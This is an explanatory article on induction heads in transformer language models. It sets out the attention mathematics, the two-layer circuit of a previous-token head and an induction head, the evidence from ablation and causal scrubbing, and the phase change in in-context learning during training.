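# Induction Heads, Recurring Motifs in Transformers, and the Model-Systems Approach from Neuroscience

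## What attention heads, circuits and motifs are

An induction head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, the head raises the probability that B comes next ([A][B] … [A] → [B]). In an example from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), the text is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", and induction heads raise the probability of "sat", and then of "on the mat". A and B can be anything, so the heads work even on random sequences that no training text contained. Researchers have found induction heads in transformers of very different sizes, so they are a good test of how well an explanation of one network holds in another. Biologists face the same problem with animals, and many study the fruit fly because it is cheap, breeds fast and shares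 a good deal with other species. A network might deserve similar attention if it is small enough to take apart and its parts recur in other networks.

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a network does by the computations inside it. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that the vast majority of this work had covered three families of model, one for images and two for text. They called it a somewhat open question whether the findings generalise.

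### Tokens, predictions and loss

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) studies small transformers with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. A preceding space can change how a word is divided. "Ralph" with a space before it is one token, but at the start of a paragraph, with no space, it splits into "R" and "alph".

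At every position in a text, the network outputs a probability for each vocabulary entry being the next token. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that does come next. The loss on one prediction is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct token, and it is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. The loss is 0 nats when the network gives the correct token a probability of 1, 0.69 when it gives it one half, and 10.8 when it spreads probability evenly over 50,000 tokens. A difference in loss corresponds to a ratio of probabilities, so a loss 0.4 nats lower means the correct token received about one and a half times as much probability, on (geometric) average.

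### The residual stream and the attention head

A transformer maintains a vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. It begins as an embedding, a vector that represents the token. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear projection and adds its output back in. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into one score, or logit, for each vocabulary entry. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results.

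Layers only add to the stream, so its final state is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the components. A researcher can therefore work out how much each component contributed directly to the logit of a given token. A component's output also stays in the stream until something cancels it, so a late layer can read the output of a much earlier one. The induction circuit depends on this because its two heads are in different layers.

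Attention heads are the parts that carry information from one position to another. A layer has many of them working in parallel, each on a small subspace of the stream, often of 64 or 128 dimensions. Let $x_i$ be the residual-stream vector at position $i$. A head has four learned matrices, and three of them produce a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

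The head compares the query at the current position $i$ with the key at every position $j$ up to and including $i$. With the scaling that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, include in the formula, the attention weights are

$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad j \le i$$

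where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The dot product is large when query and key point in similar directions, and the softmax makes the weights positive and forces them to sum to 1. A head that puts 0.9 of its attention on one earlier token has 0.1 left for all the others. The head then averages the values with these weights, and the fourth matrix maps the result back to the full width of the stream:

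$$\text{output}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the four matrices act only in pairs. The product of $W_Q^{\top}$ and $W_K$, called the QK circuit, determines which positions the head attends to. The product of $W_O$ and $W_V$, called the OV circuit, determines what the head copies from those positions and how that affects the output. Researchers can study the two circuits separately. If they record the attention weights on a text and hold them fixed, the head's output is a linear function of the residual stream.

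In an induction head, the QK circuit directs attention to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and the OV circuit raises the probability of that token. Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by these two properties, which they called prefix matching and copying, and tested for them on repeated sequences of random tokens. Prefix matching distinguishes induction heads from the many other heads that copy.

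Most transformers also have multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which apply the same nonlinear transformation to each position separately. These layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

### Circuits, motifs and universality

The vocabulary for such parts came from research on image networks. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed studying a network one neuron and one connection at a time, much as early microscopists studied tissue. Its basic unit is the feature, a direction in the space of a layer's activity (often just one neuron) that responds to some property of the input. A circuit is a set of features and the weighted connections between them.

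Their plainest example is the curve detector. An early layer of InceptionV1, an image-classification network, contains a family of neurons that respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each neuron responds to one orientation, and together they cover all orientations. When the researchers rotated an image that activated one neuron, its response faded and the neuron for the next orientation began to respond. Each neuron's weights connect it to simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. The weights are positive for detectors of similar orientation, where they follow the shape of the curve, and negative for detectors of opposing orientation. The researchers also set all the weights of such a circuit by hand, based on this explanation, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals.

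In transformers, the parts of a circuit are usually larger. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computation whose nodes may be whole attention heads and MLP layers, or features, and whose edges represent the flow of information between them. The term is used a little loosely, since "QK circuit" and "OV circuit" refer to the two halves of a single head.

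A motif is a pattern that recurs across different circuits. In the curve detectors, the weights rotate with the orientation the neuron detects, and Olah and colleagues saw this kind of symmetry in other circuits too. Another of their motifs appears in dog recognition, where InceptionV1 processes left-facing and right-facing heads in two mirrored pathways that inhibit each other, then merges them into neurons that respond to either. The term comes from biology, where it describes recurring patterns in networks of genes or nerve cells. Biologists use statistical tests to show that a pattern recurs, whereas Olah and colleagues relied on having seen the same patterns repeatedly. They expected motifs to matter a great deal, perhaps more in the long run than individual circuits, because understanding one motif helps with every network that contains it.

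That hope rests on universality, the claim that analogous features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks. Olah and colleagues offered it as a hypothesis and called their own evidence anecdotal. They had found curve detectors in four vision architectures (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network), and similar low-level features also formed when the training images showed places instead of objects. But neurons in different networks can respond to much the same images while detecting different things, such as fur texture and dog bodies. To demonstrate universality properly, researchers would have to identify the feature in each network and then show that the same pattern of weights builds it. Olah and colleagues wrote that if universality failed, researchers would have to concentrate on a handful of socially important models and hope that those stopped changing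 every year.

Induction heads have since become one of the better candidates for universality. *Zoom In* dealt with vision, but *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) points out that induction heads in different language models are alike in what they do, how they develop in training, which other heads they work with, and roughly where in the network they sit. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, in which networks converge on the same algorithms, from strong universality, in which their internal representations also converge. They find decent support for the weak form and less for the strong one, where the usual similarity measures have proved fragile. Induction heads are mainly relevant to the weak form. They are defined by their behaviour, which different mechanisms could produce, and Olsson and colleagues saw signs that GPT-2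 produces it through a second mechanism.

### Ablation and patching

An attention pattern shows where a head attends, but not whether the rest of the network uses the head's output. Researchers test this by interfering with the network while it runs.

Ablation measures how much worse a model's predictions get without a component's contribution. Researchers replace the component's output with zeros, its average output over many inputs, its output on another input, or its output on an input with added noise. The choice of replacement affects the result. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeros and noise can push later layers into states that never occur in normal use, so that part of the damage comes from the replacement itself.

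Patching uses two inputs that differ in some chosen respect. The researcher runs the network on one input, stores a component's activity, inserts it into a run on the other input, and lets everything downstream recompute. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, transferring one MLP layer's output changes the prediction from "Italy" to "France". Inserting activity from an altered input into a normal run shows whether the behaviour depends on the component, while inserting activity from the normal input into an altered run shows whether the component is enough to restore the behaviour. A finer version, path patching, changes only chosen connections and can test whether one head acts through a particular later head.

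Barez and colleagues state the corresponding standards for a whole circuit. A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if removing it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour while the rest of the model carries activity from an altered input. Few circuits are small, necessary and sufficient at once. They report that a typical circuit accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in behaviour.

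An ablation that has little effect is hard to interpret. Two heads can do similar work, so that removing either one changes little, and later components sometimes compensate for a loss upstream, an effect known as self-repair. Olsson and colleagues also caution about their own results that, in networks with MLP layers, a head's contribution may pass through interactions with those layers, in which case the size of the ablation's effect is a poor guide to the head's importance.

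If a network loses most of its ability to exploit repeated text when its induction heads are ablated, then this network, with these weights and on these inputs, needs them. The ablation doesn't show that the ability first arose because the heads formed. Both could result from a more general change in training, such as the network beginning to combine the work of different layers, which Olsson and colleagues name as a possible confound. A second network, trained from another random starting point, might also need the heads less. Studies of patients with brain injuries have a similar limit, because the patients' deficits show what an adult brain now depends on but provide much less evidence about how the faculty developed. To find the cause of a capability, researchers have to intervene in training, for example by changing the architecture so that a head can form earlier or not at all, and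 then check whether the capability also appears earlier or fails to appear.

### Two meanings of in-context learning

Much of the interest in induction heads comes from their suspected role in in-context learning, where a model improves its predictions using the prompt, without any change to its weights. Olsson and colleagues distinguish two ways to understand and measure in-context learning.

The term "in-context learning" has two senses. The first, which GPT-3 made popular, is few-shot accuracy. The prompt shows a handful of solved examples, such as sums or English words with their French translations, and accuracy is how often the model solves the next one. The second is falling loss. Later tokens in ordinary text are easier to predict than earlier ones because the model has more context to use. Olsson and colleagues used this second sense and measured it as the average loss on the 500th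 token of a text minus the average loss on the 50th. In their fully trained models with more than one layer, loss was about 0.4 nats lower on the 500th token.

Olsson and colleagues preferred to measure falling loss because it does not depend on anyone's choice of tasks, though they noted that it does not isolate any particular behaviour. On average, falling loss and few-shot accuracy go together, but they can depend on different abilities. Ordinary prose is full of repeated names and phrases, and a head that literally copies them will lower the loss on later tokens. Literal copying cannot complete a list of translations, where the French word the model needs appears nowhere in the prompt. Classification tasks fall in between, because the right label is usually in the prompt, but the head has to find an example of the same kind, and the same token may never have occurred before. Olsson and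 colleagues argue that some induction heads do this too, by matching similar tokens. Whether this looser matching accounts for few-shot accuracy is a separate empirical question, and an ablation could greatly worsen one measure while barely changing the other.

They also point out that the loss measure is a difference between two losses, and that the loss on the 50th token keeps falling during training. Gaining 0.4 nats is harder from a lower starting loss, so the measure can stay constant while the mechanisms behind it change.

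## The two-layer transformer in which induction heads were found

Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found induction heads while trying to reverse-engineer very small transformers. Their language models had zero, one or two attention layers, compared with 96 layers in GPT-3. They had no MLP layers, so attention heads did all the computation between the embedding and the logits. A typical model had 12 heads per layer with 64 dimensions each, a residual stream of 768 dimensions, and a context of 2,048 tokens. Induction heads appeared only in the two-layer models.

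### What zero and one layers can compute

A transformer with no layers embeds the current token and converts the embedding straight into logits. No information moves between positions, so the model can at best learn bigram statistics, meaning how often one token follows another. Every larger transformer still contains this direct path, which often seems to help with pairs that no general rule of grammar predicts, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

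A layer of attention adds one term for each head. Let $e_i$ be the embedding of the token at position $i$, $W_U$ the matrix that converts the residual stream into logits, and $W_{OV}^h$ the OV circuit of head $h$. If we ignore the normalisation that transformers apply before each layer, the logits of a one-layer model are

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U e_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, W_U W_{OV}^h\, e_j$$

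The first term is the direct path. Each of the other terms carries information from an earlier token through one head to the output. This involves three tokens, which Elhage and colleagues called a skip-trigram: the earlier token the head attends to, the current token it attends from, and the token whose logit changes. For example, in "keep … in mind", a head at "in" attends back to "keep" and raises the logit of "mind".

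These triples can be read off the weights, which also explain some odd errors. Suppose one head supports both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit determines how strongly "in" or "at" attends to "keep", and its OV circuit determines how attending to "keep" changes the output. The OV circuit has no access to the current token, so it makes both "mind" and "bay" more likely after either "in" or "at", including in the wrong combinations "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

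Most heads in the one-layer models used much of their capacity for copying. A head attended from the current token to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next, and raised their probability. Some heads did something close to induction: when a name such as "Ralph" appeared as the two tokens "R" and "alph", they attended from "R" back to the whole-word token " Ralph" and predicted "alph". But this relied on a link between "R" and " Ralph" that was learned in training and stored in the weights.

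Skip-trigrams only approximate what one layer can do, because the attention a head gives to one token depends on the other tokens. For instance, a head could put nearly all its attention on the word "not" whenever it appears, and so switch off every other skip-trigram it implements. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged this dependence in a note but didn't pursue it. They also compared their understanding of the model to knowing how to query a database too large for anyone to hold in mind, since the expanded OV matrix of a single head has about 2.5 billion entries.

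### Why one layer is not enough

Induction should predict B after the sequence D A B C A and C after D A C B A, because those tokens followed the earlier A. In a one-layer model, the final A produces a query, and each earlier token produces a key from its own embedding, so B has the same key whether it follows A or C. If scores depend only on the tokens, the head gives B the same attention in both sequences, and its output is also the same.

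Positional information does not solve the problem. It lets a head attend more to the token two places back, for example, which would give the right answer for both sequences but the wrong one if the gap changed. The attention score can depend on the two tokens and their positions, but not on which token came just before the one attended to.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, turned the limitation into a theorem. In their version of the task, the model must output the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current one. They proved that a one-layer transformer can do this for sequences of length $n$ only if

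$$h \, m \, p = \Omega(n)$$

where $h$ is the number of heads, $m$ the embedding dimension and $p$ the number of bits of precision. The symbol $\Omega(n)$ means that the product must grow at least in proportion to $n$.

The proof imagines two people who each hold part of the input. Alice has a list of $k$ bits, and Bob has a number that picks out one of them. They write a sequence in which Bob puts a marker before each of Alice's bits, using a question mark for the bit he wants and a zero for the others. The sequence ends with another question mark, so a model that performs induction must output the chosen bit. With only one layer, the scores and values of Alice's tokens don't depend on Bob's markers, so she can summarise her half of each head's weighted average without knowing which bit he wants. The summary takes about $hmp$ bits over all heads, and Bob combines it with his half to get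 the answer. But Alice needs at least $k$ bits to cover every possible request, so $hmp$ must grow with $k$, and therefore with the length of the sequence. Two layers need only a constant number of heads and dimensions, and precision that grows with the logarithm of $n$.

The theorem does not rule out induction in one-layer models of the size Elhage and colleagues used. Twelve heads, 768 dimensions and 16 bits give a product of about 147,000, far more than a context of 2,048 tokens. The theorem also allows any computation between the heads and the output, whereas those models had only a linear map. The argument about keys better explains why none of their one-layer models formed an induction head. Olsson and colleagues later supported that argument by building the missing information into the keys of one-layer models.

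### The circuit, step by step

In a two-layer model, a head in the first layer can supply the information that the key lacks. This head, called a previous-token head, attends from each position to the one before it and copies information about the token there into the residual stream. The residual stream at B's position then encodes both B and the fact that A came before it.

The induction head is in the second layer. Its query at the final A comes from the current token, and its keys come from each position's record of the previous token. The QK circuit gives a high score at B, where the recorded token is A. The OV circuit then reads the token at that position, B itself, and raises B's logit.

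For example, suppose the vocabulary is A, B, C and D, and each embedding is one-hot, a vector with a 1 in its token's place and 0 elsewhere. The previous-token head writes its record into four additional dimensions so that it doesn't overwrite the token. Let the induction head's score be 5 where the record matches the current token and 0 where it doesn't. For the sequence D A B C A, the induction head at position 5 computes the following.

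| Position | Token | Recorded previous token | Score for query A | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | D (the head can attend only to itself) | 0 | 0.0066 |
| 2 | A | D | 0 | 0.0066 |
| 3 | B | A | 5 | 0.974 |
| 4 | C | B | 0 | 0.0066 |
| 5 | A | C | 0 | 0.0066 |

The weight at position 3 comes from the softmax:

$$A_{53} = \frac{e^5}{e^5 + 4e^0} = \frac{148.4}{152.4} \approx 0.974$$

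If the OV circuit copies one-hot tokens unchanged, the head outputs 0.974 for B, 0.013 for A (which occurs twice) and 0.0066 each for C and D. These values are contributions to the logits, not probabilities. If the OV circuit multiplies them by 5 and nothing else contributes to the logits, a second softmax gives B a probability of about 0.98.

The required score depends on the length of the text. With one match among 2,048 positions, a score of 5 would put less than 7 per cent of the attention on the right token, because the other positions each receive a little attention even with a score of 0. Restoring the right token's share to 0.974 takes a score of about 11.2. A real induction head also has to attend somewhere when nothing matches. In the models of Elhage and colleagues, it attended to a special token at the start of the text and did nothing.

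*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two layers with one head each, and no MLP layers, are enough for this kind of induction. In its construction, the first layer uses only relative position to join each token to its predecessor, and the second layer compares content without using positional information.

### Three ways for heads to compose

The induction circuit works because one head uses another's output, which Elhage and colleagues called composition. A second-layer head has three inputs, so there are three kinds:

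- In Q-composition, the earlier head's output affects the query, and so what the later head attends from a position in search of.
- In K-composition, it affects the keys, and so which positions match.
- In V-composition, it affects the values, and so what the later head copies.

Induction uses K-composition. To see where it enters, let $u_i$ be what a first-layer head has added to the stream at position $i$, so that the stream there is $e_i + u_i$. With $W_{QK}$ for the second-layer head's QK circuit, and leaving out the constant scaling, its attention score expands into four terms:

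$$s_{ij} = e_i^\top W_{QK}\, e_j + e_i^\top W_{QK}\, u_j + u_i^\top W_{QK}\, e_j + u_i^\top W_{QK}\, u_j$$

The first term compares two tokens, as in a one-layer model. The second is K-composition, the third is Q-composition, and the last involves both. If the first-layer head attends only to the previous token, then $u_j = W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} e_{j-1}$, and the second term becomes

$$e_i^\top\, W_{QK}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, e_{j-1}$$

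which compares the current token with the one before position $j$. This is the comparison that a single layer cannot make.

The last of the four terms may rarely matter on its own. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) proves that it is zero whenever either one-sided term is zero. Across all 9,504 pairs of earlier and later heads in GPT-2, its measured strength was at most 0.35 times that of the weaker one-sided term.

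V-composition appears in the logits instead. Elhage and colleagues multiplied out the two layers and obtained a sum over every path from a token to the output:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{logits}_i ={}& W_U e_i \\
&+ \sum_{h} \sum_j A^{h}_{ij}\, W_U W_{OV}^{h}\, e_j \\
&+ \sum_{h_2,\,h_1} \sum_j \left(A^{h_2}A^{h_1}\right)_{ij} W_U W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1}\, e_j
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line is the direct path. The second covers paths through one head in either layer. The third covers paths through a first-layer head $h_1$ and then a second-layer head $h_2$. Each such pair acts like an additional head, called a virtual attention head, with its own attention pattern and OV circuit. For example, two previous-token heads together bring information from two tokens back. With 12 heads in each layer, there are 144 such pairs.

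The second layer's attention weights depend on the first layer through the four-term score, so the sum is not linear, although it looks linear. An induction head copies B directly from B's embedding, so its effect on the output belongs to the second line. The previous-token head influences the prediction by changing where the induction head attends. Someone who looked only at the attention patterns would see the induction head attend to B but could easily miss the previous-token head's role.

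Elhage and colleagues tested whether they could neglect the virtual heads. They ran the model once and saved every attention pattern. They ran it again with those patterns fixed and all head outputs kept out of the residual stream, which left only the direct path. In each further run, they added the head outputs saved from the previous run, which allowed paths through one head, then through two. The drop in loss between runs measured the contribution of paths of each length. Paths through two heads made little difference, and among paths through one head, those through second-layer heads mattered most. Because the procedure holds attention patterns fixed, its results are not evidence against Q- or K-composition.

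### Finding the circuit in a trained model

The calculation with D A B C A shows that two heads can perform induction. Elhage and colleagues tested whether a trained model worked this way by comparing its weights and behaviour with the proposed mechanism.

They began by measuring which second-layer heads could draw on which first-layer heads. For K-composition, the score was

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} \rVert_F \; \lVert W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}$$

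where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is high when the later head's keys depend on the directions in which the earlier head writes. They subtracted the value expected for random matrices of the same shape. Only K-composition stood out, between several second-layer heads and a single first-layer head, which attended mainly to the previous token and less strongly to the current token and the one two back.

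They then looked at where the second-layer heads attended. On the opening of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, these heads helped complete the name "Dursley", which the model processes as several tokens. A famous paragraph is weak evidence, so they also used a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually follow which doesn't help. The heads still attended to the token after an earlier copy of the current one.

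*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) reports a similar arrangement in another two-layer attention-only model, with two previous-token heads and two induction heads. Later in training, the induction heads' K-composition scores with other first-layer heads fell.

### The eigenvalue test

The mechanism makes two predictions about weights. The OV circuit should copy, so that each token raises its own logit, and the K-composition term should match, so that each token gives a high score to a record of itself. Both concern matrices with a row and a column for every vocabulary entry:

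$$M_{\text{copy}} = W_U W_{OV}^{h_2} W_E, \qquad M_{\text{match}} = W_E^\top W_{QK}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} W_E$$

Here $W_E$ is the matrix of token embeddings. Elhage and colleagues summarised each matrix of roughly 50,000 by 50,000 entries by its eigenvalues, because nobody can inspect that many entries one by one. An eigenvector of a matrix $M$ is a vector $v$ that $M$ only rescales, so that $Mv = \lambda v$, where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. If $\lambda$ is positive, a certain combination of tokens, such as plural words or one word with different capitalisation, raises the logits of that same combination. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, so a strong excess of positive ones suggests copying or matching.

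By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying heads, which agreed with inspection of the weights. In the two-layer model, every induction head had strongly positive eigenvalues for both matrices. The researchers considered whether selecting these heads for high K-composition had made this result circular, but the composition score measures only the size of a matrix, and a large matrix could as easily have had negative eigenvalues.

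Positive eigenvalues don't guarantee that every token copies itself. Consider a vocabulary of two tokens and

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 2 \\ -4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are 1 and 3, both positive, yet the first token lowers its own logit by 1. Each diagonal entry is a token's effect on its own logit, and the eigenvalues of any matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries (here −1 + 5 = 4). Positive eigenvalues therefore show that tokens raise their own logits on average, but not that every token does. Elhage and colleagues treated the test as strong evidence of copying but not as proof.

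### How complete the simple circuit is

After publication, Elhage and colleagues found a bug in the software behind their diagram of composition. The software reordered matrix products to save time, which leaves their eigenvalues unchanged but alters their Frobenius norm. The corrected diagram still showed strong K-composition with the previous-token head. It also showed that two of the induction heads used the output of another head, which attended to the last several tokens, so even this small model was more complicated than the textbook circuit.

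*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, a post on the Alignment Forum, measures the gap in a different two-layer attention-only model, with eight heads per layer. Causal scrubbing tests an explanation by taking everything in the model that should not matter according to the explanation and replacing it with activity from an unrelated text. If the explanation is right, the model should predict as well as before. The researchers evaluated the model after tokens for which induction tends to help. When they ran the induction heads on unrelated text, the loss rose from 0.160 to 0.213, and they measured how much of this 0.053 increase each explanation could reverse.

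The simple circuit restored 35 per cent. When its parts were tested separately, the account of the values restored 90 per cent, because the induction heads copied mostly from token embeddings. The account of the keys, which allowed only the previous-token head's record of the previous token, restored 79 per cent. Computing the queries from the current token's embedding alone restored 51 per cent, the lowest of the three.

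Much of the missing information came from three other first-layer heads, which often attended to copies of the current token anywhere in the text. Every copy has the same embedding, so this had much the same effect as attending to the current token itself. The induction heads' queries relied on the current token as altered by these three heads. The researchers rewrote the three heads as if they always attended to the current token, and let queries and keys draw on the last three tokens instead of one. The revised explanation restored 86 per cent. A looser one, which left these heads and the previous-token head unchanged, restored 91 per cent.

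In the revised account, the model still matches the present context to an earlier one and copies what came next, but a head can compare the last two or three tokens, which can make it more selective than a head that compares only one. Elhage and colleagues had already called the two-head circuit the minimal way to build an induction head and had seen more elaborate versions in other models. Barez and colleagues describe the circuit as sufficient for induction in the two-layer model. This is best read as a claim that the two heads can perform induction, because a trained model may get much of its performance from additional paths.

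### A second way to build an induction head

A different circuit can produce the same behaviour. In exercises published alongside the paper on the Transformer Circuits Thread, readers construct one using "pointer arithmetic", which treats positions as addresses.

In the sequence D A B C A, a first-layer head at the final A attends to the earlier A and copies its position, 2. A second-layer head adds one and uses the result as its query, so it attends to position 3 and copies B. This is Q-composition, because the first head's output enters the query. A linear map can easily add one if the network represents positions by sines and cosines, since moving one place rotates each sine–cosine pair by a fixed angle.

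The Q-composition version needs positional information in the residual stream, where a head can copy it. Elhage and colleagues' models added this information only to the queries and keys, which ruled that version out, and rotary attention, a widely used alternative, has the same effect. A model might recover positional information that was never added to the stream, but *Induction heads illustrated*, a walkthrough on the forum LessWrong, reports no known case of induction heads forming that way. The walkthrough also notes that the Q-composition version seems to form less easily even when positions are in the stream, though much depends on the architecture. GPT-2 adds positions to its stream, so either circuit is possible there.

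### What the small models left out

Leaving out MLP layers made the mathematics tractable, because the rest of the model was linear once the attention patterns were fixed. But Elhage and colleagues called the omission a major weakness. They had made much less progress on MLP layers, whose neurons they found hard to interpret, and the nonlinearity in those layers prevents the path expansion. They estimated that their methods could account for less than a third of a standard transformer's parameters, since many attention heads also interact with MLP layers.

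"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" argued that induction heads could explain in-context learning in small two-layer models. It also reported many induction heads in large models, built on K-composition with a previous-token head, but left the evidence to a later paper. It speculated that virtual attention heads, which hardly mattered in two layers, might become important in deeper networks. It claimed that small two-layer models often contained the circuit in its simplest form, but not that all of them did. Its detailed analysis covered one model, examined only after training, so it could not show when the heads had formed or whether the model's in-context learning had improved at the same time.

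## Thirty-four language models followed through training

Olsson and colleagues followed up the two-layer study by tracking 34 language models through training. They proposed the much stronger hypothesis that induction heads might be the mechanism for most in-context learning in large transformers, and described their evidence as preliminary and indirect.

Literal copying could hardly account for that much in-context learning, so the hypothesis relies on a looser version of the rule. A head would complete [A′][B′] … [A] → [B], where A′ resembles A and B′ resembles B in some internal representation. For instance, A and A′ might be the same word in two languages.

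Large models contain MLP layers, which rule out the weight-by-weight analysis that worked in the two-layer model. Olsson and colleagues compared their alternative to neuroscience. A neuroscientist can learn what part of a brain does by watching it develop, studying patients with injuries to it, perturbing it in animals, or looking at a few relevant neurons. The paper's rough counterparts are checkpoints saved during training, ablations, changes to the architecture, and close study of a few heads. Olsson and colleagues also likened ablation to a knockout experiment, in which biologists disable a gene to find out what it does.

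### The models

The small models had one to six layers, with 12 heads per layer, and came in versions with and without MLP layers. Each trained on about 10 billion tokens, and the researchers saved 200 evenly spaced checkpoints of each. They trained a second set of small models on internet books alone. Six full-scale models ranged from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion, but these had only 14 or 15 checkpoints each, saved at step counts that doubled each time. The last group had a modified architecture that makes induction easier. The researchers trained every model once, so they could not compare random seeds.

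### How to score a head

Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behavior on repeated random tokens, because they could measure this behavior in a model of any size.

For the prefix-matching score, they drew 25 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common ones, and repeated the sequence four times. The score is the average attention that a head gives, from each token, to the tokens that followed earlier copies of it. For a sequence of $N$ tokens that appears twice, a simpler version from *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) amounts to

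$$S = \frac{a_{N+1,\,2} + a_{N+2,\,3} + \dots + a_{2N-1,\,N}}{N-1}$$

Here $a_{i,j}$ is the attention from position $i$ to position $j$. In A B C D E A B C D E, $N$ is 5 and the second A is at position 6, so the first term is the attention from that A to position 2, which holds B. A perfect head scores 1. With $N$ = 1,000, a head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.0007.

The copying score measures the other half of the definition. The researchers converted a head's output directly into logits, subtracted the mean, and kept only the increases. They then computed the share of the total increase that went to the token the head was attending to, and rescaled it to run from −1 to 1.

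In small attention-only models, both scores agreed well with measures based on the eigenvalues of the weights, so the behavioural definition picked out heads with the expected circuit. The scores form a continuum, so any cut-off is a convention. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counts heads that score above 0.3. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that prefix matching alone is enough to identify induction heads, since nearly all heads copy to some degree. But in their full-scale models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that attended to the right token and lowered its logit, which prefix matching alone would count as induction heads.

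Induction heads formed in the last layer of the small attention-only models, but mostly in the first half of the layers in the 24- and 40-layer models.

### The phase change

Olsson and colleagues computed the in-context learning score, the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, on 10,000 texts at every checkpoint. The score was under 0.15 nats early in training, rose to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. For large models, the rise took up perhaps 1 to 2 per cent of training.

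Induction heads formed in the same window, as the prefix-matching scores of some heads rose abruptly. One-layer models developed no induction heads and little in-context learning.

The change was also visible in the overall loss. A loss curve normally flattens steadily, but here it had a bump where the loss fell more steeply than just before or after. The curve was convex everywhere else. Since the curve averages over many thousands of tokens, a visible bump suggests a widespread change. By comparison, Olsson and colleagues expected the effect of learning arithmetic to be microscopic on the same curve.

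To see whether the predictions themselves changed direction, they measured each checkpoint's loss on one token from each of the 10,000 texts. They then reduced each checkpoint's vector of 10,000 losses to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation. The path of each model with more than one layer turned sharply during the phase change.

In the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", a phrase that occurs several times. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. A mechanism that copies whatever followed a token's previous occurrence would explain that error, but a general improvement in language modelling would not.

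None of this proves that the heads caused the improvement. Olsson and colleagues ruled out a scheduled change in training settings as the trigger. The evidence for this is slightly less clear in the small models, because their phase change came at about 1 to 3 billion tokens and overlapped with the gradual increase in learning rate over the first 1.5 billion. But one-layer models had the same schedule and no phase change, so the schedule cannot be the whole explanation.

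Another confound is the order of the training data. Apart from the experiments with a different dataset, all the models saw the same tokens in the same order, so an unusual stretch of text could have affected them all at once. The models trained only on books also went through the phase change, which is evidence against this explanation. A special batch of text is also unlikely because, in the later *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), induction heads kept developing even when the researchers masked 95 per cent of the training samples in the window where the heads normally emerge. According to *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), it was still unclear in 2025 what determines the timing.

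The coincidence in timing is also measured much less precisely in large models. A small model has a checkpoint about every 50 million tokens, which gives about 40 during its phase change. The full-scale models have one at 2.15 billion tokens and the next at 4.3 billion or later, so at most one falls within the window of 2.5 to 5 billion, and two abilities that emerged a billion tokens apart could look simultaneous.

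Even an exact coincidence could have a common cause, such as the models beginning to combine layers at this point.

### What a constant score can hide

More than 75 per cent of the final in-context learning score appeared during the phase change. Olsson and colleagues noted that one might naively attribute this share to induction heads. They considered the attribution more solid for the phase change than for the end of training, because the mechanisms could change while the score stayed the same.

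The score was also nearly the same in a two-layer model and in one with 13 billion parameters. The models still differed only slightly when the researchers compared the last token of the context, the 8,192nd, with various earlier ones, so the similarity did not depend on choosing the 50th and 500th tokens.

Larger models did predict better at every position, but they gained most of this advantage within the first ten tokens, perhaps because they have stored more knowledge about the world and need less context. A score that starts at the 50th token cannot detect this early gain, and it would also miss any other ways large models have of using a short context.

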